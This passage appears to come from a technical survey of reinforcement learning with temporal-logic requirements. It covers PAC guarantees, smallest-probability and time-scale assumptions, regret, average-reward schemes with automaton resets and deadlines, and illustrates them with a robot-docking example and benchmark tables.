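Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning algorithms on F dock in the two-button environment. These paired each of five reward schemes published between 2014 and 2020, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, with each of three standard learning methods. They lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps and varied the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each combination of algorithm, p and number of samples, they estimated the probability that the algorithm learns a policy within 0.1 of the best.

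With enough samples, this probability rose from 0 to 1 for each value of p, but the number of samples needed to reach 0.9 increased steeply as p fell. The results were similar in a grid world with traps, where the robot's moves failed with probability 0.6 to 0.9 and the algorithms got up to 150,000 samples.

The owner of a real robot doesn't know p, and so can't tell how many samples are enough. The theorem already implies this for every algorithm, including those developed later. In the experiment, algorithms that people use in practice needed more samples when p was smaller, as the bound predicts, even in an environment with three states.

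### Assuming a smallest probability

The proof relies on transitions that are too rare to show up in the samples. A known lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition rules these out. A robot that pushes a door can never conclude from failures alone that the door is locked. But if any door that can open does so with probability at least 0.01 per push, 459 failed pushes are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that it is locked. Likewise, 459 crossings without a slide would show with the same confidence that the wet tile is harmless, whereas without p_min they would only put an upper limit on the risk.

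*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm for reachability properties such as F dock. The algorithm counts how often each action has led to each state, and uses these counts to compute a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of reaching the dock from each state. It treats any probability that the samples haven't yet accounted for as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound. It stops when the two bounds for the starting state are within ε of each other.

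The upper bound can fail to converge to the correct value when the robot can go round in circles. Suppose a lift takes the robot either to the dock or to a circular corridor without an exit, each with probability 1/2. The lower bound for the lift converges to 0.5, which is correct, but the upper bound stays at 1. Each tile in the corridor gets its upper bound from the next tile, and all of them started at 1, so no update ever lowers them. The algorithm has to recognise such a circle and lower the upper bounds of its tiles to the value of the best exit, which is 0 here because there is no exit. It needs p_min to bound the probability that the robot has missed a possible exit, which is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ after the robot has tried an action n times.

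An earlier algorithm from 2014 also relied on p_min, but according to Ashok and colleagues it was purely theoretical. Even for a process with 12 states, it could need to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before updating a single value. Their own algorithm reuses samples better and often gives reasonably precise bounds within minutes. If the owner stops it early, it returns the bounds it has reached, which may still be as wide as 0 to 1.

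Ashok and colleagues call p_min a relatively light assumption in many realistic settings. In chemical systems, for example, limits on the reaction rates are usually known, and for a model written as a program, one can read p_min from the code. The assumption is harder to justify for a real floor. There it means that the robot either never slides at a given spot or slides on at least 1 crossing in 100, and the samples can't settle a claim about such rare events. If the claim is false, the guarantee doesn't hold. For example, a door that opens on one push in 1,000 has a 63% chance of staying shut through the test's 459 pushes, in which case the robot gives up on a door that could have opened.

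### Assuming a time scale

One can assume a limit on how long the environment takes to show its long-run behaviour, instead of assuming a smallest probability. Under a fixed policy, a run in a finite environment ends up, with probability 1, in a set of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps visiting every state. Whether the run satisfies a property like G F dock depends only on which set this is. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, define the ε-recurrence time T of a policy as the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a set twice. The T of an environment is the largest value for any policy that depends only on the current state.

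If the owner knows T, the learner can proceed as follows:

1. It treats each action in each state as unknown until it has tried it k times. In its model of the environment, unknown actions lead to guaranteed success.
2. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it for T steps from the start.
3. It updates the model and repeats step 2.
4. It stops once its policy can reach only known actions within T steps.

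This optimism draws the policy towards unknown actions. With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps on which the learner's current policy is worse than 9ε from the best is, up to logarithms, at most of order

S³AT³/ε⁴.

Perez and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the agent has to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes. The guarantee was only for a satisfaction probability within 0.3 of the best, but every observed run produced an optimal policy. In another test, on a chain of 8 states, a much smaller k was usually enough.

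A known p_min also implies a limit on T, namely

T ≤ 2S · log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_minˢ),

where the exponent s is the number of states S. With 12 states, ε = 0.05 and p_min = 0.2, this limit is about 20 billion steps, compared with an actual T of 19 in the grid. Knowing the time scale directly is therefore worth far more than knowing p_min, but the owner of an unfamiliar building is also less likely to know it. Ashok and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that assume a known mixing time, another measure of how fast a system settles down, because it is at least as hard to compute.

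A third quantity, the expected conditional distance, makes it easiest to see what these assumptions achieve. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee used it for PAC guarantees in 2024. It is the expected number of steps to the goal, counting only runs that reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends the approach to games between two players. Suppose some optimal policy has an expected conditional distance of at most L. Then cutting its runs off after

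H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps lowers its probability of reaching the goal by at most ε/2. This follows from Markov's inequality, by which at most a share L/H of the successful runs take longer than H steps.

If the robot needs 100 steps on average to reach the dock and the owner accepts an error of 0.1, then H is 2,020. The learner can replace F dock with "reach the dock within 2,020 steps", which is finitary, and learn that property to within ε/2. Under this assumption, the guarantee holds only in environments where F dock is almost the same as a finitary property. A known recurrence time has a similar effect for all of LTL, because T steps are then almost always enough to tell how a run will continue.

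### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, drop the requirement that somebody supply p_min. Their algorithm guesses it and keeps lowering the guess. It works in stages k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in stage k it sets all three of its parameters to 1/2ᵏ:

- its guess for the smallest transition probability,
- its tolerance ε,
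- its failure probability δ.

In each stage, the algorithm simulates runs and adds them to its model of the environment. It then merges the sets of states that it treats as closed, computes lower and upper bounds as Ashok and colleagues do, and outputs a policy. During the simulations, it mostly takes the actions that looked best in the previous stage, but with a fixed probability it picks an action at random.

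The proof that this works has three steps:

1. At some stage, the guess drops to the true p_min or below. From then on, the PAC guarantee holds, provided that each stage uses enough simulations. The policy from stage k is within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
2. For reachability, some optimal policy chooses a fixed action in each state. There are only finitely many such policies, so there is a positive gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, any policy within the tolerance is exactly optimal.
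3. The failure probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

So with probability 1, there is a stage from which the algorithm outputs only optimal policies. Suppose the smallest transition probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.01. Then the guess is low enough from stage 10 and the tolerance from stage 7. The probability that the algorithm ever outputs a suboptimal policy from stage 10 onward is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + …, or about 0.2%. An earlier method, which uses long-run average rewards, only ensures that the policies' satisfaction probabilities approach the best one.

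The gap can be tiny. If all the transition probabilities are fractions, and D is the largest common denominator needed for any one action in any one state, Palasamudram and colleagues show that the gap is at least

(2D)^(−2AS) · 2^(−2S).

With 10 states, 4 actions and D = 10, this is about 10⁻¹¹⁰, and the tolerance falls below it only at stage 366. As with the known bound on the discount factor, the real gap is usually much larger, but calculating it requires knowing the environment.

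Algorithms for the rest of LTL can be built around an algorithm for reachability. In the product of the environment and an automaton for the requirement, the learner first finds the states from which some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1. Which states qualify depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. The best policy then maximises the probability of reaching one of these states. For G not stairs, they are the states from which the robot can avoid the stairwell forever, so the learner has to solve a reachability problem even when the requirement is a safety property.

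### Good policies before good bounds

Palasamudram and colleagues ran their algorithm ten times on each of nine benchmarks, mostly models of communication protocols and distributed algorithms. The policies settled at a median of stage 2 and a mean of stage 2.3. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | States | States seen | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage at which it settled | Samples until then |
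|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 14% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |
| Consensus 2 | 272 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

On Rabin 3, the algorithm found an optimal policy after seeing only 4% of the states. No policy can reach the goal on Zeroconf, so every policy is optimal and the benchmark tests little. The best policy always succeeds on six of the nine benchmarks. It succeeds about half the time on Pacman and CSMA 2-2, which needed the most samples.

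The lower and upper bounds took much longer to settle than the policies. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the policy was optimal by stage 2, but the bounds only began to converge around stage 16. At stage 2, the algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/4, and it allows an error of 1/4 with probability 1/4. Stopping there would have given an optimal policy without any good evidence that it was optimal.

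The experiments don't test the full guarantee. The proof requires a number of simulations that Palasamudram and colleagues call "astronomically large", so they used a much smaller number, which grows with the square of the stage and in proportion to the number of states found so far. They also used a simpler rule to decide when a simulated run has got stuck. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, argues more broadly that LTL methods that guarantee optimal policies need too many samples, and that it is unclear how to choose the parameters on which their guarantees depend.

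However much computing power is available, no finite number of stages can confirm or refute the promise that "from some stage on, every policy is optimal". This is because the promise is a persistence property, with the form F G optimal if we treat the sequence of stages as a run. Even after a hundred identical policies in a row, a transition too rare to have appeared so far might still change the result. Bounds that have converged certify the policy only if the current guess is at or below the true p_min, which the algorithm can't check. The theorem of Yang and colleagues therefore still holds. The algorithm finds an optimal policy at some finite stage, but nobody can compute that stage in advance from ε, δ and the size of the environment alone.

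### Counting the losses along the way

An owner who uses the robot while it learns may care less about the final policy than about what the learning costs. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure this cost over K episodes as the regret

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K),

where v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy used in episode k. They call a learner regret-free if R(K)/K goes to 0.

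Their algorithm first handles properties like (not stairs) U dock. In each episode, it uses the observations so far to compute an interval for every transition probability, picks the policy that would be best if the most favourable values in those intervals were true, and follows it from the starting state. The robot might circle forever without docking or falling, so each episode has a deadline, after which a reset ends it. Majumdar and colleagues choose the deadlines so that the number of episodes that exceed them and the total regret from the other episodes both grow more slowly than K. The total regret grows roughly as √K, so if we ignore constants, the average loss per episode is 1% after 10,000 episodes and 0.1% after a million.

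The resets let the algorithm handle dead ends. UCRL2, a well-known regret-free algorithm that works without resets, requires a communicating environment. The algorithm of Fruit and colleagues doesn't, but it still assumes that the agent can return to its starting state. Resets matter even in a building without dead ends, because the automaton in the product often makes irreversible transitions, such as the one from "intact" to "fallen". For other LTL requirements, the algorithm first learns which transitions are possible, which requires a known lower bound on the transition probabilities, as in the method of Ashok and colleagues. It then reduces the problem to reaching some states while avoiding others. In a grid world, it converged in fewer episodes than the algorithm of Perez and colleagues.

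Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a regret-free learner may use bad policies infinitely often. Suppose a learner uses a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a perfect one in all the others. Its regret after K episodes is at most √K, so it is regret-free, but it never stops making serious mistakes. With probability 1, the staged algorithm eventually stops making them. The advantage of the regret bound is that it applies to a finite number of episodes, so the owner can use it to decide when to end training.

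### Learning with a prior

The PAC guarantee treats every environment alike, whereas a Bayesian learner's prior makes some more likely than others. Hau and Abate apply the Bayesian approach to LTL. Before each step, their agent draws possible environments from its current belief and simulates what might happen in them with a tree search that also tracks the automaton's state. To make rewards less rare, the agent gets a small reward for progress within the automaton.

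They compared it with a similar learner that doesn't build a model. The table shows three tasks on a slippery 10-by-10 grid. Success is the percentage of test runs that satisfied the requirement.

| Task | Bayesian agent | Learner without a model |
|---|---|---|
| two goals in order, avoiding unsafe cells | 99.4% success after 75 episodes | 96.8% after 125 |
| three goals in order | 99.8% success after 75 episodes | 99.5% after 125 |
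| two goals, each infinitely often | 4.5 rounds after 300 episodes | 3.9 rounds after 400 |

For the task that requires infinitely many visits, Hau and Abate counted completed rounds, because no test run can show that the visits will continue forever. The search depends heavily on the automaton. When they left its state out of the search, success on the task with three goals fell to 8%.

During training, a cautious version of the agent can also use its model to look one step ahead and switch to its second-best action if the best one seems too likely to lead somewhere unsafe. On the task with unsafe cells, this reduced the average number of violations over 40 episodes from 21.5 to 18.7, about 13%. It made hardly any difference in the first ten episodes, presumably because the model had not yet learned which cells were unsafe.

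Hau and Abate report these results without a bound on the number of samples. In the lobby with two buttons, a prior can make a few presses enough on average. Suppose the learner considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability that no press works in N tries is then 1/(N + 1) on average, so four presses reduce the average probability of choosing the wrong button to 10%. This works because the prior assigns little probability to very small values of p. If the buttons actually work once in a million presses, the learner's choice after four presses is still almost a coin toss.

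## 2022 to 2026: average reward for agents that are never reset

Most guarantees for learning agents rely on resets or a simulator. A robot learning in the real world may have neither. In that case, it learns in one unbroken run, and its early mistakes remain part of that run.

Average reward suits such an agent better than discounted reward. It is the limit, as T grows, of

(1/T) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}].

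Suppose the robot earns nothing for 10,000 steps and then earns 1 at every step. Its average over T steps is 1 − 10,000/T, which approaches 1 as T grows. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same delay multiplies its discounted return by about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Adding a finite stretch at the beginning therefore doesn't change the average reward, and it can't break an absolute liveness property either. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) uses this similarity to turn absolute liveness properties into rewards. Kazemi and colleagues published an extended version in March 2026.

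Discounting, by contrast, amounts to assuming resets. Suppose that at each step, somebody carries the robot back to its starting state with probability 1 − γ. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) proves that the robot's average reward is then 1 − γ times the discounted return it would have without resets. With γ = 0.99, a reset comes every 100 steps on average.

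### The case against discounting

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that researchers should stop using discounted return as the objective for tasks without episodes. One reason they give is that the discount factor changes which policy is best, as it did with the short route and the detour. In a version of their example, the robot repeatedly chooses between two loops of five steps each. One loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the other gives a reward of 2 on its last. The second loop has twice the average reward, but a discounted learner prefers it only if γ is above 0.84.

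Their main argument concerns environments with too many states for a table with an entry for each. Learners then use function approximation, a compact formula such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. Under discounting, one policy is better than another only if its return is at least as high from every state. With a table, there is always a policy that is best from every state. Among the policies a network can represent, one may be better from the hallway and another from the office, in which case neither is best.

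To rank such policies, one has to weight the states. Weighting the starting state most heavily makes little sense if the robot may never return there. The natural weight is d(s), the share of time that the policy spends in state s. If v(s) is the discounted return from s and r̄ is the average reward, then

Σ d(s) · v(s) = r̄/(1 − γ).

This holds because a robot whose state has distribution d still has that distribution after each step, so its expected reward is r̄ at every step. With these weights, policies rank in the same order as under average reward for any γ.

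The argument doesn't apply to learners that use tables, as Kazemi and colleagues do in all their experiments. In a finite environment, every discount factor above some critical value also gives policies that maximise the average reward. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that the critical value depends on the unknown environment and that algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. They also accept that discounting may be useful inside an algorithm that maximises something else. One drawback of average reward is that it gives no weight to states that the robot visits only finitely often.

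### Resetting the automaton instead of the robot

An example is F G dock in a building with two tiles, a hallway and a dock. At each step, the robot chooses which tile to be on next. The automaton starts in "undecided". When the robot is on the dock, the automaton can move to "settled", which represents a guess that the robot will stay there forever. In "settled", every further step on the dock is a marked transition. If the robot then leaves the dock, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there.

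A robot that explores will leave the dock sooner or later. Once it has left, with a reward of 1 for each marked transition, it can never earn any more reward, even if it returns to the dock and stays there. The building is communicating, but its product with the automaton is not, because no path leads from "failed" back to "undecided". The usual average-reward algorithms have no guarantee on such a product.

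Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that leaves the robot where it is and returns the automaton to its starting state. The rewards are

- 1 for a marked transition;
- c, a negative number, for resetting the automaton;
- 0 for everything else.

The new action makes the product communicating, meaning that the robot can get from any pair of tile and automaton state to any other. It goes to its starting tile, resets the automaton, and follows a path from there to the desired pair. Absolute liveness makes the reset legitimate. If the robot last resets the automaton at step 5,000 and the automaton accepts the rest of the run, the whole run satisfies the property.

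In the building with two tiles, the main options compare as follows.

| Behaviour | Average reward | F G dock |
|---|---|---|
| stay in the hallway | 0 | violated |
| dock, leave once the automaton has settled, and never reset it | 0 | violated |
| dock for one marked step, leave, reset, return, and repeat | (1 + c)/4 | violated |
| stay on the dock with the automaton in "settled" | 1 | satisfied |

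The general proof considers policies that choose a fixed action in each product state:

1. A policy that resets the automaton only finitely often has an average of at least 0, because finitely many penalties vanish from the average.
2. Among the policies that keep resetting it forever, let m be the smallest share of steps spent on resets. A policy with share p has an average of at most pc + (1 − p). If c is below −1/m, this is negative, so no such policy is optimal.
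3. If the best average is 0, no policy can satisfy the property with positive probability. If it is positive, every set of states in which the robot may end up has the same average, since the robot could otherwise move from a poorer set to a richer one. Each set therefore contains marked transitions, and the robot takes them infinitely often with probability 1.

In a communicating environment, the highest achievable probability of satisfying an absolute liveness property is therefore always 0 or 1, so the learner never has to weigh a 90% chance of success against an 80% chance.

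But the threshold for c depends on the environment. Suppose the robot must eventually stop falling and must dock infinitely often, and it can climb out of the stairwell by a ramp. At a near dock, it earns 1 per step but slips into the stairwell with probability 0.01 at each step, and then needs 10 steps to climb out, reset the automaton and return. Its average reward is (100 + c)/110. A far dock is safe, but the robot can be on it only every tenth step, so its average there is 0.1. With c = −1, the near dock has the higher average, even though the robot falls infinitely often there. The far dock has the higher average only if c is below −89. If the robot slips once in 10,000 steps, c has to be below about −9,000.

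Even a large enough penalty doesn't rule out bad policies with unlimited memory. In the building with two tiles, the robot could dock for one marked step, leave and reset, return for two marked steps, leave and reset, return for three, and so on. With c = −1, its average reward after 1,000 rounds is 0.992, and for any c the average approaches 1 because the resets become rarer. Yet the robot leaves the dock infinitely often, so it violates F G dock.

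The learning algorithm in the experiments, Differential Q-learning, searches only for policies with a fixed action in each product state. It keeps an estimate r̄ of the best average reward alongside its table of values Q. After an action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, it computes

δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

and moves both Q(s, a) and r̄ a small step in the direction of δ. Its convergence theorem requires a communicating product, besides the infinite exploration that ordinary Q-learning needs.

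### Ten benchmarks in one lifetime

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with Hahn's sink and Bozkurt's two discount factors on ten benchmarks. For each method and benchmark, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps without resetting the environment. On many benchmarks, the older methods failed with all 200 combinations. On every benchmark, at least one combination for the new method produced a policy with satisfaction probability 1.

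Only the new method could reset its automaton, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from average reward. With one success in 200, the owner still has to find the right settings.

In a second comparison, the older methods could reset the environment, and Kazemi and colleagues tuned all three methods by hand. The table shows the training times for six of the benchmarks, averaged over five runs.

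| Benchmark | States in the product | Average reward, no resets | Hahn's method, with resets | Bozkurt's method, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 s | 20.23 s | 9.88 s |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 s | 3.88 s | 8.79 s |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 s | 1.81 s | 2.61 s |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 s | 7.09 s | 12.56 s |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 s | 3.45 s | 3.09 s |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 s | 3.94 s | 2.33 s |

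All three methods learned optimal policies. The new method was the slowest on the two largest benchmarks, but it also had to recover from its own mistakes. A penalty of −1 was enough on eight of the ten benchmarks, but the penalty on "adverse" was −150.

### Why the scheme has no place for G not stairs

G not stairs is not an absolute liveness property, since adding a single fall to the start of a safe run makes the run unacceptable. Resetting its automaton from "fallen" to "intact" would erase a real violation. The average reward wouldn't reflect the fall either, because a robot that falls once and then works perfectly has the same average as one that never falls.

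The scheme can handle "eventually φ" for any satisfiable requirement φ. For G not stairs, this gives F G not stairs, which allows any finite number of falls. For (not stairs) U dock, it gives F dock, because the original requirement holds from the moment the robot docks, so falling beforehand is no longer forbidden.

The communicating assumption also excludes the stairwell that the robot can't leave. Kazemi and colleagues make this assumption so that the agent can correct early mistakes. Their guarantee therefore covers only buildings where the robot can recover from every fall, and it doesn't limit the number of falls.

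They relax the assumption slightly for properties that are both absolutely live and stable, such as G F dock. The environment may then also contain states that the robot will eventually leave for good under every policy, such as being inside a delivery van it rolls out of. The relaxed assumption still excludes the open stairwell, because the robot can stay in the hallway forever or fall and stay at the bottom forever.

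Other recent work on continuing tasks makes similar assumptions. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) uses average reward for agents that keep learning and assumes a communicating environment. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026), which studies learners that must decide from their own data when to stop, also assumes a communicating environment.

### All of LTL, with more memory

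Alur and colleagues had asked whether average reward could express every LTL requirement. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can, including for safety properties and in environments with dead ends.

They first show that the rewards must depend on past moves. Suppose the robot must visit the dock exactly once. If each reward depends only on the current move, a robot that docks once and then waits in the hallway forever has the same average reward as one that waits there from the start.

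Their solution is a reward machine, an automaton that pays out rewards. It works as follows:

1. It records every transition that the robot has taken in the product so far.
2. From this record, it computes sets of product states with one prescribed action per state. A robot that follows these actions forever stays in the set and satisfies the requirement.
3. It pays 1 per step while the robot follows the prescribed actions in such a set. If the robot deviates, the machine pays nothing until the robot discovers a new transition.

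The machine prescribes a single action because a choice of actions could let the robot earn rewards without satisfying the requirement. For G F dock, if a set contained both the hallway and the dock and allowed waiting, a robot that waited in the hallway forever would earn rewards.

The record may be incomplete at first, but if the robot keeps following the prescribed actions, it discovers all their possible outcomes with probability 1. A policy's average reward therefore never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and the two have the same best value. If a policy's average reward is within ε of the best, its satisfaction probability is also within ε of its best value. For G not stairs, the machine gives no reward after a fall, so a single fall reduces the run's average to 0.

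However, the machine can be very large, because it needs a separate state for every possible record. With 2 tiles, 2 actions and an automaton with 2 states, there are 16 conceivable transitions and so 65,536 possible records. With 10 tiles and 4 actions, there are 800 conceivable transitions and about 10²⁴¹ possible records. If the owner knows in advance which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

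| | Kazemi and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | absolute liveness properties | all of LTL |
| Environments | communicating | any finite environment |
| Extra memory | none beyond the automaton | all transitions seen so far |
| Training | one unbroken run | a simulator |
| Unknown threshold | penalty c | none |

Le and colleagues' product is usually not communicating, so they can't use the standard algorithms for average reward and need a simulator. They instead solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the tolerance is 1/k and the failure probability is 1/k². As with the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, the policies are all optimal from some round onward with probability 1, but nobody can say in advance which round. The method covers requirements that Kazemi's cannot, but it doesn't help a robot that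 can't be reset.

### Ever rarer visits

The owner may want the robot to do other work between visits to the dock. Kazemi and colleagues study agents that must satisfy an absolute liveness property and, subject to that, maximise a separate average reward. Suppose the requirement is G F dock, and the robot earns 1 for each step it stays in the hallway and cleans. Moving to the dock and moving back each take one step and earn nothing.

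If the robot cleans for k steps between visits, each round takes k + 2 steps, so its average reward is

k/(k + 2).

The average reward is 0.8 for k = 8 and 0.98 for k = 98. To come within ε of the maximum of 1, the robot needs k ≥ 2/ε − 2, which is 198 for ε = 0.01. No fixed k is best, because k + 1 always earns more. More generally, under any finite-memory policy that docks infinitely often with probability 1, the robot spends a positive share f of its time on the dock, so its average reward is at most 1 − f.

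With unlimited memory, the robot can do better by waiting longer before each visit to the dock. It cleans for 1 step before its first visit, 2 before its second, 3 before its third, and so on. Its average reward after n rounds is (n + 1)/(n + 5), which approaches 1 as n grows, so it loses no average reward in the long run. It also satisfies G F dock, because it still docks infinitely often. It makes about 1,400 visits in its first million steps. If it instead doubles the cleaning time after each visit, it makes about 20, and it still satisfies G F dock with a long-run average of 1.

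To learn policies with finite memory, Kazemi and colleagues add a switch to the reward machine. While the switch is off, the robot earns its ordinary reward. At each step, the switch turns on with probability β. While it is on, the robot earns less than the worst ordinary reward at every step. A marked transition turns the switch off. The robot can also turn it off by taking a large penalty, which keeps the product communicating. In the cleaning example, the robot cleans for 1/β steps on average before it has to dock, so its average reward is 1/(1 + 2β), or 0.98 for β = 0.01. For any ε, a small enough β and large enough penalties give policies that satisfy the property whenever that is possible and earn within ε of the best average.

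In tests on seven small environments with 2 to 28 states, the learned policies satisfied their requirements with probability 1. On the two-state example, the average reward was 0.999, compared with a maximum of 1. On the others, the best possible average was 0, and the learned policies' averages ranged from −0.100 to 0.004.

To reach the maximum exactly, Kazemi and colleagues keep the learned policy and lower β towards 0 as the robot runs. Their theorem requires only that β go to 0, but β must also fall slowly enough for the robot to keep docking. If β is 1/(i + 1)² at step i, the switch turns on only finitely often with probability 1, so the robot eventually stops docking. If β is 1/(i + 1), the robot docks infinitely often with probability 1, but only about 14 times in the first million steps.

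G F dock doesn't specify how often the robot must dock, so the frequency depends on something else. When only marked transitions are rewarded, the robot docks as often as it can, because each visit adds reward. Once it can get more reward by cleaning, it no longer has that reason to dock often. If its battery lasts 500 steps, the owner needs it to dock at least every 500 steps, which G F dock doesn't require.

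## Up to 2026: deadlines and finite episodes in place of liveness

If the robot's battery lasts 500 steps, the owner can require that, at every step, the robot docks within the next 500 steps. One could put a deadline on every liveness requirement in this way. Robots wear out and training episodes end, so no real run is infinite, and a requirement that no finite record can refute may seem empty. Edsger Dijkstra made a similar argument in *Position paper on "fairness"*, manuscript EWD 1013. According to Lamport's note on *EWD 1013*, Dijkstra called fairness meaningless because nobody can verify it by observing a system for a finite time.

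### From "eventually" to "within n steps"

Let F≤100 dock mean that the robot docks within 100 steps. This is short for

dock or X (dock or X (dock or …)),

with 100 nested X's. A visit to the dock at any step from 0 to 100 makes the prefix good, and 101 states without a visit make it bad. One or the other has happened by step 100, so the property is finitary, and therefore both a safety and a guarantee property. Finitary properties are also the only LTL properties with a PAC guarantee.

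A monitor for F≤100 dock doesn't need a floor plan to detect every failure, but it detects the failure of a robot at the bottom of the stairwell only at step 100. The battery requirement, G F≤500 dock, is a safety property too, but it isn't finitary, because a robot that has always docked on time can still be late the next time.

The type of property that a deadline in seconds expresses also depends on how the clock behaves. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992), Henzinger accounts for this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. The full argument is in Henzinger's thesis, *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991). For example, if every entry in a robot's log has a time stamp, the type of the property "whenever the battery is low, the robot docks within 60 seconds" depends on what one assumes about the time stamps.

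| Assumption about the time stamps | Type of property | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | liveness | a later entry could still record a visit to the dock with an earlier time stamp |
| they never decrease | neither | "low at 0 s, still not docked at 61 s" is a bad prefix, but a log whose clock stays at 0 s forever has no bad prefix, even if the robot never docks |
| they never decrease, and they eventually pass every number | safety | if the robot fails to dock in time, some entry shows that the 60 seconds are over |

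The assumption that time stamps eventually pass every number is a liveness property, so the deadline moves the liveness from the robot to the clock. Henzinger recommends writing such requirements in the style of liveness, which is often more intuitive, and proving them by the simpler methods for safety.

A clock can also keep advancing without ever reaching one second, as happens if the robot's steps take 1/2 second, 1/4 second, 1/8 second and so on. Abadi and Lamport warn in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time* that people can write programs with this fault by accident. They also show that treating deadlines as ordinary safety properties can mislead. Suppose each of two systems must send a 0 by noon if it receives one by noon. A standard rule for combining safety properties seems to imply that both will send a 0, but if each system waits for the other, neither sends anything. The paradox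 arises only if the systems can respond instantly, and it disappears if one of them has to send its 0 unconditionally.

### The case for keeping "eventually"

Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that Dijkstra's argument would make termination meaningless too, since nobody can refute "the program stops" by watching it for a finite time. Lamport later added that the real argument for fairness is that it is useful for reasoning about concurrent systems.

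Liveness is useful partly because the true bound is often unknown. A program's designer, for example, may not know how fast the computers that run it will be. *Finitary Fairness* compromises by assuming that some bound exists without specifying it. A program proved correct under this assumption works for all choices of bounds on the processors' speeds. For the robot, the corresponding requirement is "there is a number k such that the robot docks at least every k steps". This is still a liveness property, because a large enough k accommodates any delay so far. But it is stricter than G F dock, which only requires the robot to dock infinitely often. A robot that cleans one step longer before each visit satisfies G F dock but eventually exceeds every k.

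Proving eventual success also takes less information and calculation than proving a deadline. Suppose the robot has to clean several rooms before it docks. Its rank can be a pair of numbers, the rooms left and the tiles left in the current room. Each step lowers the number of tiles or finishes a room, and this can't go on forever, however large the next room is. Proving a deadline would require knowing the size of every room and adding up all the steps.

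The choice of deadline can also change which policy is best. Suppose the robot stands at a door with the dock right behind it. Each push takes one step and gets the robot onto the dock with probability 0.02. The robot can instead take a ramp, which needs 10 steps and ends in the stairwell with probability 0.1. Without a deadline, the best policy is to keep pushing, which succeeds with probability 1 and never leads to a fall.

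With a deadline, the best policy is to push until only 10 steps are left and then take the ramp.

| Deadline | Success if it only pushes | Success if it takes the ramp at once | Success under the best policy | Falls under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 9.6% | 0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| 10 steps | 18.3% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 50 steps | 63.6% | 90% | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 100 steps | 86.7% | 90% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
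| none | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

If the robot must stick to one method, the ramp is better for deadlines from 10 to 113 steps and the door is better for longer ones. If the battery dies at step 100, rushing down the ramp at the last minute makes sense. But if the owner picked 100 only because it is a round number, the robot takes that risk for no benefit, and a robot that keeps pushing and docks at step 101 counts as a failure.

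### Four substitutes for infinite runs

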